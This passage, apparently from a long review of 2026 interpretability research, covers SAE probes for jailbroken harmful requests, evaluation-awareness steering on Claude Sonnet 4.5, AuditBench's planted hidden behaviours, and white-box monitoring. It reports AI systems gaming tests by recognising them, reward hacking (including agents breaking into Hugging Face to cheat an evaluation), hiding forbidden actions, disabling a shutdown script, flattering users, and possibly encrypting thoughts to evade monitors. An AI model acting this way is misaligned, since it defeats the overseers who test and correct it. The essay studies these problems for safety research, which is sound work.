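Suppose the original model's loss is 2.00, and removing the weight raises it to 2.10. If restoring the weight where the program predicts it matters lowers the loss to 2.02, the program recovers 1 − (0.02 / 0.10), or 80 per cent, of the weight's effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.09, the other places account for 10 per cent. A program passes if it recovers at least 75 per cent and the other places account for no more than 25 per cent. It must also select no more than half of the text, since a program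 that always output "yes" would otherwise pass.

The researchers applied this test to weights sampled from the MLPs of two sparse models, one of them from the OpenAI team, and two ordinary ("dense") models. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | On the text used to write the program | On new text | Reliably, over ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
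| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

This supports sparse training, because the two story models have the same design and differ mainly in sparsity. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that mattered most passed reliably. But even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no reliable short description. A description that passes also covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. The low figures for dense models may mean that single weights are the wrong thing to describe. Pieces from a decomposition might work better, as might neurons, which the agents used by Tigges and colleagues described fairly well.

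AI agents can also do most of the work in a research project. In *J-space, open models*, Elie, who is not an expert in the subject, describes reading an Anthropic paper about directions in a model's middle layers that steer what it writes. Elie brainstormed follow-up questions with Anthropic's model Fable and let it run six experiments almost on its own, on questions such as when in training this structure forms and whether it carries over from one model to another. Elie would never have had time to do this alone. Fable also did most of the write-up, which includes advice to readers to look at the figures and ask their own agents to explain them.

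Someone without training in the field can now produce a substantial set of interpretability experiments as a side project. But Elie suspects that the design would not entirely make sense to a specialist, and a reader who follows the advice may never find out whether it does.

### Explanations that nobody has time to check

If agents described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B and a person spent five minutes checking each description, the checking would take about 38,000 hours, or 19 years of full-time work. Checking a random sample is much faster. If 300 randomly chosen descriptions all turn out to be right, the checker can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of all the descriptions, or nearly 4,600, are wrong. That error rate may be low enough for studying how the model usually works, but the neurons behind a rare and dangerous mechanism could easily be among those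 described wrongly.

Automatic tests are a better way to check descriptions than reading them, as the results for Pythia-70m show. The language model found a description that fitted the original text for 12 per cent of the weights, but only 0.4 per cent passed the strictest test. Anyone who had read the descriptions alongside that text would have found many convincing.

In mathematics, a program can check a proof line by line, regardless of who or what wrote it. Interpretability has no equivalent yet, partly because researchers do not agree on what a correct explanation is. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a formal standard that an automated search could aim for. They describe the cost of explaining a model as a sum:

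total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

The second term measures faithfulness, since a poor explanation needs many corrections. The search should be for the shortest explanation whose errors stay below a chosen limit. That limit applies both to the final output and to every part of the model the explanation covers, so an explanation cannot pass by giving the right answers for the wrong reasons.

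This would give agents a clear target, but someone still has to choose the limit, the unit of error and the data. An agent that searches hard for a high score is also likely to find any weakness in the scoring, such as the way causal scrubbing sometimes rewards omissions. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universal measure of how complicated an explanation is for a person, so they use a measure based on the model's structure instead. The shortest explanation by that measure may still be too complicated for anyone to follow.

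### Trusting the AI that explains

An AI system that writes explanations could be mistaken or deliberately hide something. The danger depends on how much of the work it controls. In the experiment on single weights, the researchers' code selected the weights and scored the programs. A dishonest language model could have withheld a good description, but the weight would then have counted as unexplained, and people could have seen the gap. An agent that decides what to investigate and writes the conclusion can leave something out without creating a visible gap.

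Using several explainers makes it less likely that results depend on one model's quirks, though models trained on similar data may share the same blind spots. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, for example, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash for most of their work and repeated the main results with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers can also plant a hidden behaviour in a model and see whether an agent finds it. Success would show that the agent can find behaviours like the planted one and that, at least in a test, it reports them.

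These safeguards weaken as the model under study becomes more capable. Gemini 3 Flash is far more capable than the small models it was explaining, but a developer explaining its strongest model has to use that model, a close relative or something weaker. A weaker model is easier to trust but may miss important parts of the explanation.

Reading the explainer's written reasoning may not settle the question either. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers want interpretability partly because they cannot rely on what models write about themselves, so relying on what models write about other models gains little without an independent check.

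### More labour and less time

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that a research agenda should count as promising if it could produce useful results with ten years of effort, plus perhaps a lot of AI labour. By that standard, AI's rapid improvement in 2026 is good news, because agents might do ten years' work in much less time.

The same agents also help developers build new models. If they make interpretability and capabilities research both five times faster, ten years of progress in each would take two years, and the explanations would arrive no earlier relative to the systems they are meant to explain. AI labour helps interpretability catch up only if it speeds up interpretability research more than capabilities research.

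AI agents may speed up language model development more than interpretability research, because they make the fastest progress where a computer can score each attempt. Developers of language models have always had such a score in the loss, while interpretability researchers still disagree about how to score an explanation. Better tests would show which explanations are wrong and give agents something worthwhile to optimise. Parameter decomposition and the experiments on single weights are well placed to benefit from agents, since both already have tests that need no human judgement.

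The time available may be short. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. No published work makes a full account of a frontier model likely in that period. The largest decomposed language model has four layers, and its short explanations recover about a tenth of its training. A more realistic goal is a partial account of one narrow behaviour in a frontier model, using either a bridged sparse model or a decomposition of some of the weights. Agents could do much of this work.

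## What do partial methods achieve, and why have laboratories turned to them?

A team that needs results within 18 months can check whether a tool that reads or changes activations detects or prevents a behaviour better than the alternatives do, without having to explain the behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to judge its own work this way after it tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task and got the opposite of what it had predicted.

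### A prediction about harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the test in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to make models transparent, these tools should already make something new possible. They chose the task of detecting from a model's activations whether a user wanted help with something harmful, even when the user had added a jailbreak, which is text meant to get a model past its safeguards.

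They compared two kinds of probe on a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h values are the activations, and training sets the w values and b so that harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. The other kind, an SAE probe, uses only one to 50 entries from an autoencoder's dictionary in place of the activations.

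The team predicted that SAE probes would work better than linear probes on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe has thousands of adjustable numbers, so it can fit coincidental patterns in the training examples that don't hold elsewhere. A probe limited to a few meaningful entries, such as ones for danger or violence, should be less able to do this.

The researchers trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, some with one of four jailbreaks. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with two jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. They measured the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

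The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A single dictionary entry could not separate even the training prompts. About 20 entries could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind. But they did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to outperform the probe. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

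The autoencoder's inexact copying, described earlier, caused part of the problem because the copies lost information that the probes needed. When the researchers trained linear probes on the copies instead of the real activations, the score fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

This does not fully explain the result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might do worse than a linear probe. Smith and colleagues admit that in hindsight they are much less sure what an ideal autoencoder should have achieved. The comparison also slightly favoured the linear probe. One of the dictionary entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts did so by detecting question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues from the data, which kept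 them from misleading the linear probe as well.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods can also expose such flaws in a dataset. They tested SAE probes on a wide variety of datasets, and the probes rarely outperformed other methods. The two studies share authors, so they are not entirely independent. Researchers at Anthropic did find a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biological misuse.

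Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing research on autoencoders, though they kept them as a tool. The probing results alone would not have changed the team's direction, but other groups had reported similar disappointments when they used autoencoders to steer models or make them forget things, and the team thought that good uses for a major advance should not be so hard to find. They turned to comparing models before and after training, and to studying models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length.

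They were also surprised by how well the linear probe worked. It is one of the oldest and simplest methods in the field and takes very little compute to run, yet it was almost perfect at a task that had looked difficult.

### An audit that found no misbehaviour

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, announced a broader change in strategy. In its main example, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

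Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a steering vector to weaken this recognition. The version that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In outline, the method is:

v = h(test) − h(ordinary)

h′ = h − αv

The first line computes a vector by taking the model's activations on a prompt that suggests a test and subtracting its activations on one that doesn't. The second multiplies that vector by a chosen strength α and subtracts the result from the model's activations during the real tests. With the vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8 per cent of cases.

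The model's true rate of misbehaviour could be higher than 8 per cent, because the vector only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. It could also be lower, because subtracting something from a model's activations can disturb it in unintended ways, and some of the misbehaviour may be a side effect. Google DeepMind calls telling such side effects apart from the intended effect a core difficulty of this kind of work. One check is to subtract random vectors of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises as much. Even if much of the 8 per cent was a side effect, Anthropic had learned that a score of 0 per cent on these tests was not evidence of good behaviour.

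Steering with a simple vector did not require anyone to work out how the model recognises a test. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the vector, although researchers had hoped they would find cleaner directions for steering. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, makes the same point in a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

### Judging research by proxy tasks

The DeepMind team gives two main reasons for the change. First, it was disappointed with the progress that ambitious work, including its own, had made against the technical obstacles described earlier. Second, by 2025 models had begun to show hints of scheming, cheating and awareness of tests, so researchers could study these problems in real systems instead of preparing for them in the abstract.

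The team also wants its work to pay off within about ten years. It particularly values work that would help if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, arrived within two to five years.

The researchers also blame how they measured progress. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, trying to make the copies of a model's activations more accurate for a given number of active entries. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a slightly smaller error would make possible. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda thinks he did not learn much in the first half of that year.

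Their remedy is the proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for a goal the researchers can't yet study directly. A good one is a task where success would really persuade the team that it had come closer to the goal. For awareness of tests, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Developers will want to know how well aligned future models are.
2. To find out, they need models that don't behave differently when someone is testing them.
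3. Nobody can experiment on future models, so take a current model that recognises tests and try to suppress the effect.
4. Start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and invent something new only if these fail.

This leaves some room for curiosity. A researcher might explore an interesting phenomenon for two weeks, then look for a proxy task to check the findings, and move on if there isn't one. A proxy task can also test understanding. For example, if one direction in a model's activations makes it refuse harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply.

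The team acknowledges the main danger, that researchers may improve on the proxy without getting closer to the goal. A lie detector that only detects when a model thinks something like "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark and still miss a model that lies more carefully. Defenders of ambitious research go further and argue that such tasks measure the wrong thing.

Google DeepMind calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and can't rule out that more time and investment would make it work. It argues that one more researcher is likely to do more good on tasks relevant to safety, not that ambitious research should stop. Someone could accept this and still want a few teams to pursue the older goal. More contentiously, the team would judge even ambitious work by its results on practical tasks rather than by how closely an explanation approximates the model.

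The team still uses sparse autoencoders to discover things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's internal signals for whether it has information about a person or place. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team thinks collecting examples and training a probe works better.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had pursued full understanding for longer than almost anyone. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year, away from breaking networks down into interpretable parts and towards nearer-term safety work.

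The statement puts less weight on disappointment than DeepMind's does and more on the demand for explanations of what AI systems do. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Someone has to find out why and explain it in terms the public can follow. Lindsey points out that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation drove the decision. Rohin Shah hoped interpretability would make this kind of diagnosis possible.

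According to 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese article about the statement, the team's researchers change the context, run the model again, examine its activations and try to locate the parts involved. AI research agents have made some early progress in finding parts connected with alignment problems.

The team has kept some of its older ambition. It still does basic research on how models think and how training in one situation affects behaviour in others, but it now describes models at several levels of abstraction instead of working only from the smallest parts upward. The neuron studies by Shone and Dunlap, which are closer to the original programme, came from a fellowship at Anthropic.

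Two leading teams have moved in the same direction, which is some evidence that full understanding will not arrive soon, since both know the methods well and had good reason to want them to work. It is weaker evidence that full understanding is impossible, because a team that expects to need answers in two years may sensibly put aside a project that could succeed in 15. The teams also did not decide independently, since DeepMind's announcement drew on Anthropic's work and appeared a year before Anthropic's own announcement.

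### Finding planted secrets

An auditing game tests whether investigators can find a problem without being told what it is. One group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden goal, and another group tries to discover it. In the best-known game, which Marks and others ran in 2025, three of four teams found the goal. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read the replies.

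This shows that access to more than a model's answers can help a great deal, but it doesn't show how much of the help came from interpretability. Sparse autoencoders helped to extract the hidden goal, but searching the training data by meaning also worked well, and that requires no knowledge of the network's internals. A developer auditing its own model would have both the data and the weights, while an outside auditor might have neither.

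Testing tools on one model with one secret can't show which tools are best. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it, and used two methods to teach the models not to confess (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

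The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the test model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. They ran 16 audits for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Type | Successful audits (%) |
|---|---|---|
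| None, chat only | Black-box | 35.5 |
| Many varied text completions | Black-box | 58.0 |
| Many varied simulated user messages | Black-box | 53.2 |
| Many varied forced openings | Black-box | 51.6 |
| Summaries from an automated auditor, Petri | Black-box | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3 |

The three most successful tools prompted the test model in unusual ways. They had it continue plain text outside the chat format, write the user's next message, or begin its answer with chosen words. A helper model generated many different inputs for each tool, and without it the tools did no better than ordinary chat.

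The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model, and steering towards honesty made the agent perform worse.

These rates depend on how the researchers scored the agent. An audit could count as successful even if nine of the agent's ten guesses were wrong, and a developer who did not already know the answer would have to investigate all ten. The rates also depend on how the models were trained. With varied text completions, the agent succeeded on more than 80 per cent of the models trained on documents, but this tool helped much less on those trained on conversations. A real model with an unwanted behaviour has probably not been trained on 40,000 documents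 describing it, as the document-trained models were, so the higher figures are likely to be too optimistic.

The comparison may also understate the value of white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which produced good evidence in separate tests often failed to help the agent, because it used them too little, could not distinguish the evidence from noise, or did not draw the right hypothesis from it. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools.

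A tool with a lower average success rate can still be useful, because a developer can use several tools, and different tools can be better at finding different behaviours. The agent did worse overall with the summaries from Petri than with chat alone, but it found a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 audits with the summaries, compared with 17 with chat alone. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, it succeeded 37 times with the summaries and 60 times with chat alone.

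*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives a further reason not to read too much into any ranking. A "model organism" is a model deliberately trained to misbehave. The paper re-examines 19 such models with harmless quirks, using the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations directly into words. The lens revealed the quirks better in models that still did well on tests of general knowledge (correlation 0.76). So clumsy training can damage a model in ways that make a tool look worse than it is. Some training also leaves obvious traces of the planted behaviour in the activations, which can make a tool look better than it is. A success rate on artificial models therefore may not carry over to a naturally trained one, and it is hard to say whether it will be too high or too low.

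### Putting activations into words

A newer group of tools describes activations in ordinary language, so that an investigator doesn't have to interpret a list of dictionary entries. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced one that works much like a sparse autoencoder, with text in place of the dictionary entries. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

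activation → description → rebuilt activation

Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original. If the description leaves out something important, the second copy can't restore it, so the description has to carry a lot of information.

This training doesn't directly reward the description for being true. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which a phrase like "the user is a nurse" helps rebuild an activation that has nothing to do with nurses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested. For example, the descriptions could reveal a user's occupation that the model had inferred from context.

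Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed these findings in other ways. On an automated auditing test, agents with the tool outperformed those without it, and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data, an advantage that the winning teams had in the 2025 game. This is a better result for white-box methods than *AuditBench* had reported three months earlier.

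Neither result gives an error rate, which would show how often the tool reports a thought the model did not have and how often it misses one the model did have. Both are hard to measure because nobody has a list of the model's actual thoughts for comparison. The nearest substitute is to plant a behaviour in a model and count how often the tool helps someone find it. *AuditBench* did this for a related tool, the activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. The agent did better with the oracle than with chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

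Another approach, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts at a model's intermediate layers. For each layer, researchers estimate how small changes in the activations would affect what comes later, then average the estimates over many positions in text. Some positions give very noisy estimates that spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the activations into groups and largely discards those that produce poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did. They call the work preliminary, and this result does not show how often the new version is right.

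### Catching misbehaviour as it happens

Audits take place before release or after an incident, while monitoring takes place as the model works. Probes have a big practical advantage for monitoring because they can check every step with very little extra computation. A probe only calculates a weighted sum of numbers the model has already produced.

Deception is the most obvious thing to look for. Smith and colleagues mention a study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did, just as they had with harmful requests. This result supports choosing the simpler probe, but it does not show how many lies a probe would miss in a new model. A developer would worry most about a model that lies carefully enough to defeat a benchmark.

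Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire's researchers also built probes that detect reward hacking in real time. The company has a commercial interest in this result, as it did in its neuron studies. Reward hacking had become an urgent subject in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation.

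Suppose that one action in 10,000 is a reward hack, and that a probe catches 90 per cent of hacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless actions. Out of a million actions, 100 are hacks. The probe catches 90 of them and also flags about 10,000 harmless actions. A person or a slower, more careful AI monitor then has to check about 10,000 actions instead of a million. But the probe misses the other ten hacks, so it wouldn't prevent any irreversible harm they might do.

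Internal methods can also show that another safeguard isn't working. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of models before and after "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who knew this would not treat an unlearned model as harmless just because it gave wrong answers in a test.

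### When models write down less of their reasoning

Developers typically monitor an AI agent by having another advanced model read its actions and written reasoning. This works only as long as the reasoning reveals what the agent is doing. The UK's AI Security Institute tests new models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The changes that Anthropic and OpenAI have seen in their newest models, mentioned earlier, also suggest that monitoring is becoming harder.

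If a model can plan an attack without writing the plan down, a monitor that reads its text can detect the attack only once the model acts, when it may be too late to stop it. The planning must still happen in the activations, where a white-box monitor might detect it. Lindsey gives this as a reason why developing, testing and using such monitors is increasingly urgent.

The greater need for white-box monitors doesn't make them more dependable. They might even be harder to train for unwritten reasoning, because researchers have much less evidence for labelling examples of a model's thoughts when it hasn't written them down. According to 新浪网, Anthropic considers its current white-box methods too unreliable to be the main line of defence, though they can already help to find problems that black-box monitoring might miss. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more generally that many monitoring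 techniques are new and that researchers have a poor understanding of how well they work.

An unreliable white-box monitor can still be worth adding to a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. If the reasoning monitor misses 10 per cent of attacks and the white-box monitor catches half of those, the share that gets through falls to 5 per cent. The white-box monitor could achieve this while catching far fewer than half of all attacks. The most useful measure of it is therefore how often it catches attacks that the reasoning monitor misses, and its overall accuracy matters less.

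### Useful results without a guarantee

The Sonnet 4.5 audit rules out complete failure in the strict sense. Anthropic had a test result that looked excellent, and work on the model's internals showed how misleading it was. The audit also partly answers Charbel-Raphaël, who could not name a mechanistic technique that beat more classical ones on a realistic task. In principle, Anthropic could instead have written tests realistic enough to fool the model, but Google DeepMind argues that this is very difficult, at least in the long run.

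It is less clear how much credit the ambitious programme deserves. The vector that worked required no dictionary or circuit, and the DeepMind team says the project was not really mechanistic interpretability. The team credits the researchers' skill with model internals, which they had developed through the older research. A sceptic could still reply that people could have learned the same skill with less effort. The hidden goal in the 2025 auditing game is a better example for the ambitious programme, because sparse autoencoders came directly out of the attempt to list a model's features.

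None of these methods can support a claim like "this model will never lie". Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic approaches are suitable or sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle badly, which are the failures people most wanted interpretability for. On *AuditBench*, the agent failed to find the right answer in 42 per cent of audits even with the best tool, although every model had a planted behaviour and the agent had ten guesses.

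Repeating an audit only partly solves this problem, because the chance of success depends heavily on the behaviour. With chat alone, the agent found the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 audits and the habit of deferring to users in only 17. If every attempt instead had an independent 58 per cent chance of success, three attempts would all fail only about 7 per cent of the time. In practice, further attempts with the same tool would mostly find the easy behaviours again, so a developer would gain more from a tool that fails on different behaviours.

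## Why pursue research that may fail?

Probes and steering vectors already help developers audit models, but nobody can fully explain how even a small language model works. Leo Gao defended the pursuit of a full explanation in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published four days after Google DeepMind announced its turn to pragmatic work. Speaking for himself and not for OpenAI's interpretability team, he argued that the point of research is to make big bets with big payoffs. Anyone can promise a big payoff, so the promise alone doesn't justify the bet. Full understanding would also have to do something that simpler methods can't, and come soon enough to make a difference.

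### Finding out what is going on

Gao compares understanding a model to using a debugger. A programmer without one adds lines that print a few values, runs the program again and guesses at the fault. Each run gives little information, and it can easily mislead. With a debugger, the programmer can inspect the program's state directly and often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects understanding to help most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, as they may when researchers suspect a model of scheming (secretly working against its developers).

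An investigation by Google DeepMind shows how much researchers can learn without examining a model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal, and had been told that the system would shut down before it could finish them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied.

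Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same fix, and DeepMind's team could only speculate about why because it had no access to those models' internals. Gemini was also an easy case, because it wrote down the reasoning that explained its behaviour. Gao's argument is about harder cases, which will become more common if models write down less of their reasoning. That would make a debugger more valuable, but no easier to build. Anthropic's attribution graphs, the nearest thing to a debugger for a commercial model, gave researchers satisfying insight on only a minority of prompts.

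### Will it apply to the next model?

Gao expects artificial general intelligence to look very different from current models, so researchers need knowledge that will still apply to it. If researchers understand why an alignment method works, they can better judge whether it will keep working, and they may get some warning before it fails. By comparison, someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works doesn't know what will break it again. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point, and that their users are just hoping the methods last long enough.

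In a 2023 post, Charbel-Raphaël questioned whether we can learn much about future systems from interpretability, because researchers mostly use it to explain what someone has already noticed. For example, researchers can track the loss during training and test models on random sequences to see that the models suddenly learn to copy repeated patterns. Induction heads explain this change, but nobody needed to know about them to detect it. Researchers also observed grokking before anyone explained why a network can suddenly learn a general rule long after memorising its training examples. In a later review of the post, Charbel-Raphaël still knew of no case in which interpretability had reliably predicted future systems.

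Google DeepMind adds that it is hard to tell which knowledge will carry over to later systems, and that much of the field's work doesn't. If AGI arrives soon, the team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models, so studying current models closely would be good preparation. The team accepts that foundational research makes more sense for someone who expects a very different kind of AI, but even then it would favour topics that have stayed relevant for years and across model designs, such as superposition.

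The bracket-counting circuit described earlier is some evidence for Gao's view, because explaining one model revealed a weakness in other models, which nobody had explained. However, this was only one weakness, and all the models were small.

### Signals that wear out

A commenter on Gao's essay argued that ambitious interpretability could eventually achieve more than pragmatic methods, many of which find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it. If developers train a model to score lower on a deception probe, the model can do so by becoming honest or by deceiving people in a way the probe does not detect, and training rewards both.

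Developers can reduce this pressure by using the probe only to choose among finished models. Suppose ten of their 20 models are deceptive, and the probe flags nine of those and none of the honest ones. They then keep 11 models, only one of which is deceptive. Using the same probe again will not help, because it misses that model.

If developers understood why a model was deceptive, they could correct the cause, perhaps by changing the part of training that rewarded deception. The commenter also thinks that a model might find it harder to hide from a deep explanation than from a simple signal. Another commenter warned that an advanced AI might encrypt its thoughts, which would make them unreadable to a monitor. The network would still need a mechanism for using those thoughts, and a complete account of its weights would have to include that mechanism, although it might not reveal what the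 thoughts were.

However, developers can sometimes find and fix a cause without looking inside the model. In 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users to an extreme degree. Potts points out that people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no circuit or other mechanistic analysis played a part. Potts supports interpretability research but wrote in August 2025 that it still had no safety success story. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came soon afterwards, but it used a steering vector, without an explanation of why the model behaved as it did.

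Charbel-Raphaël also cites an older warning that optimising against interpretable thoughts makes the remaining thoughts harder to interpret. The warning could apply to detailed explanations as well as to probes. Nobody can test whether detailed explanations withstand this optimisation better than probes do, because nobody has such an explanation for a large model.

The higher ceiling is a good reason to want ambitious interpretability to succeed, but not a reason to expect it to. The commenter thought it might succeed in time because some existing lines of research look reasonably promising, there may be more than a few years left, and AI could do much of the work. They guessed that opponents mainly disagree about how promising the existing research is. A year later, Anthropic's team was concentrating on work likely to help within 18 months, so people also disagree about how much time is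 left.

### What should count as progress?

Finally, Gao argues that researchers can measure their progress without a firm definition of full understanding. Developers have made rapid progress towards artificial general intelligence without an agreed definition of that either. As an example of progress, Gao cites the much smaller circuits, of only about half a dozen channels and neurons, that the team now finds in sparse models.

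Google DeepMind compares basic science without clear milestones to fumbling in the dark. It thinks that research with frequent feedback makes faster progress even if AGI is 20 years away, so short timelines are not its only reason to doubt long bets. Gao's measurements do provide feedback on how well an explanation fits a model, but DeepMind wants to know what researchers can do with the explanation. The comparison with AI capabilities also has a weakness, because although language models with lower loss have generally been more useful, nobody has shown that a better circuit score makes a model safer.

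*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (Yogesh, 2026) argues that the pragmatic standard can lead interpretability research away from understanding models. Understanding a model and improving a chosen metric are separate goals, and a method can do well at either without doing well at the other. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but a pragmatic comparison sets the results against black-box methods that avoid it. If only projects that beat those methods survive, the field will select for raising the metric, even when another project would have taught researchers more.

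*AuditBench*, described earlier, shows how this could happen. Its success rates measured the tool and the AI investigator together. A team that judged its work only by those rates would drop the white-box tools, including those whose evidence the investigator failed to use.

Yogesh gives the example of natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and the description may be untrue. Yogesh therefore thinks these autoencoders may eventually fail both to explain models and to be useful in practice. That seems too pessimistic about their practical value, since they helped investigators in Anthropic's tests. But their example shows that a tool can be useful without explaining how a model works.

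Google DeepMind argues that a practical task can also test understanding, for example by requiring researchers to find a small prompt change that stops a model from deceiving anyone. Many researchers pursuing ambitious interpretability would accept such tests. How useful they are depends on how precisely researchers define them. Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that calls for pragmatic work won't make it clearer what works until their proponents formally define a "concrete task".

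### Discoveries that nobody planned

Any scoring system may miss the most important discoveries if nobody can foresee their uses. A commenter on Google DeepMind's statement asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. In a 2023 reply to Charbel-Raphaël, Richard Ngo similarly wrote that it would have been very hard to describe useful applications of electricity before anyone understood it.

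*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes the argument with the history of glass. By 1600, artisans on the Venetian island of Murano were making lenses for spectacles, which was pragmatic and valuable work. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope and showed the Venetian Senate that it could reveal ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no military use, and discovered moons orbiting Jupiter.

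A reader objected that Galileo was not just idly curious, because he hoped to settle some of the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and added a passage about the dispute over whether the Earth orbits the Sun. The correction brings the two sides closer, because Galileo could not have predicted what he would find, but he had a question in mind and a quick way to look for evidence.

These examples also come from a biased sample. Potts lists number theory, information theory and neural networks among the fields that were once dismissed and later became important. Such lists leave out the dismissed fields that never became important. If four out of a hundred neglected fields eventually transform the world, we learn little about a new field's chances from those four until we also count the other 96. Delay is also a problem for safety, because a discovery that takes a century to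 become useful would probably come too late.

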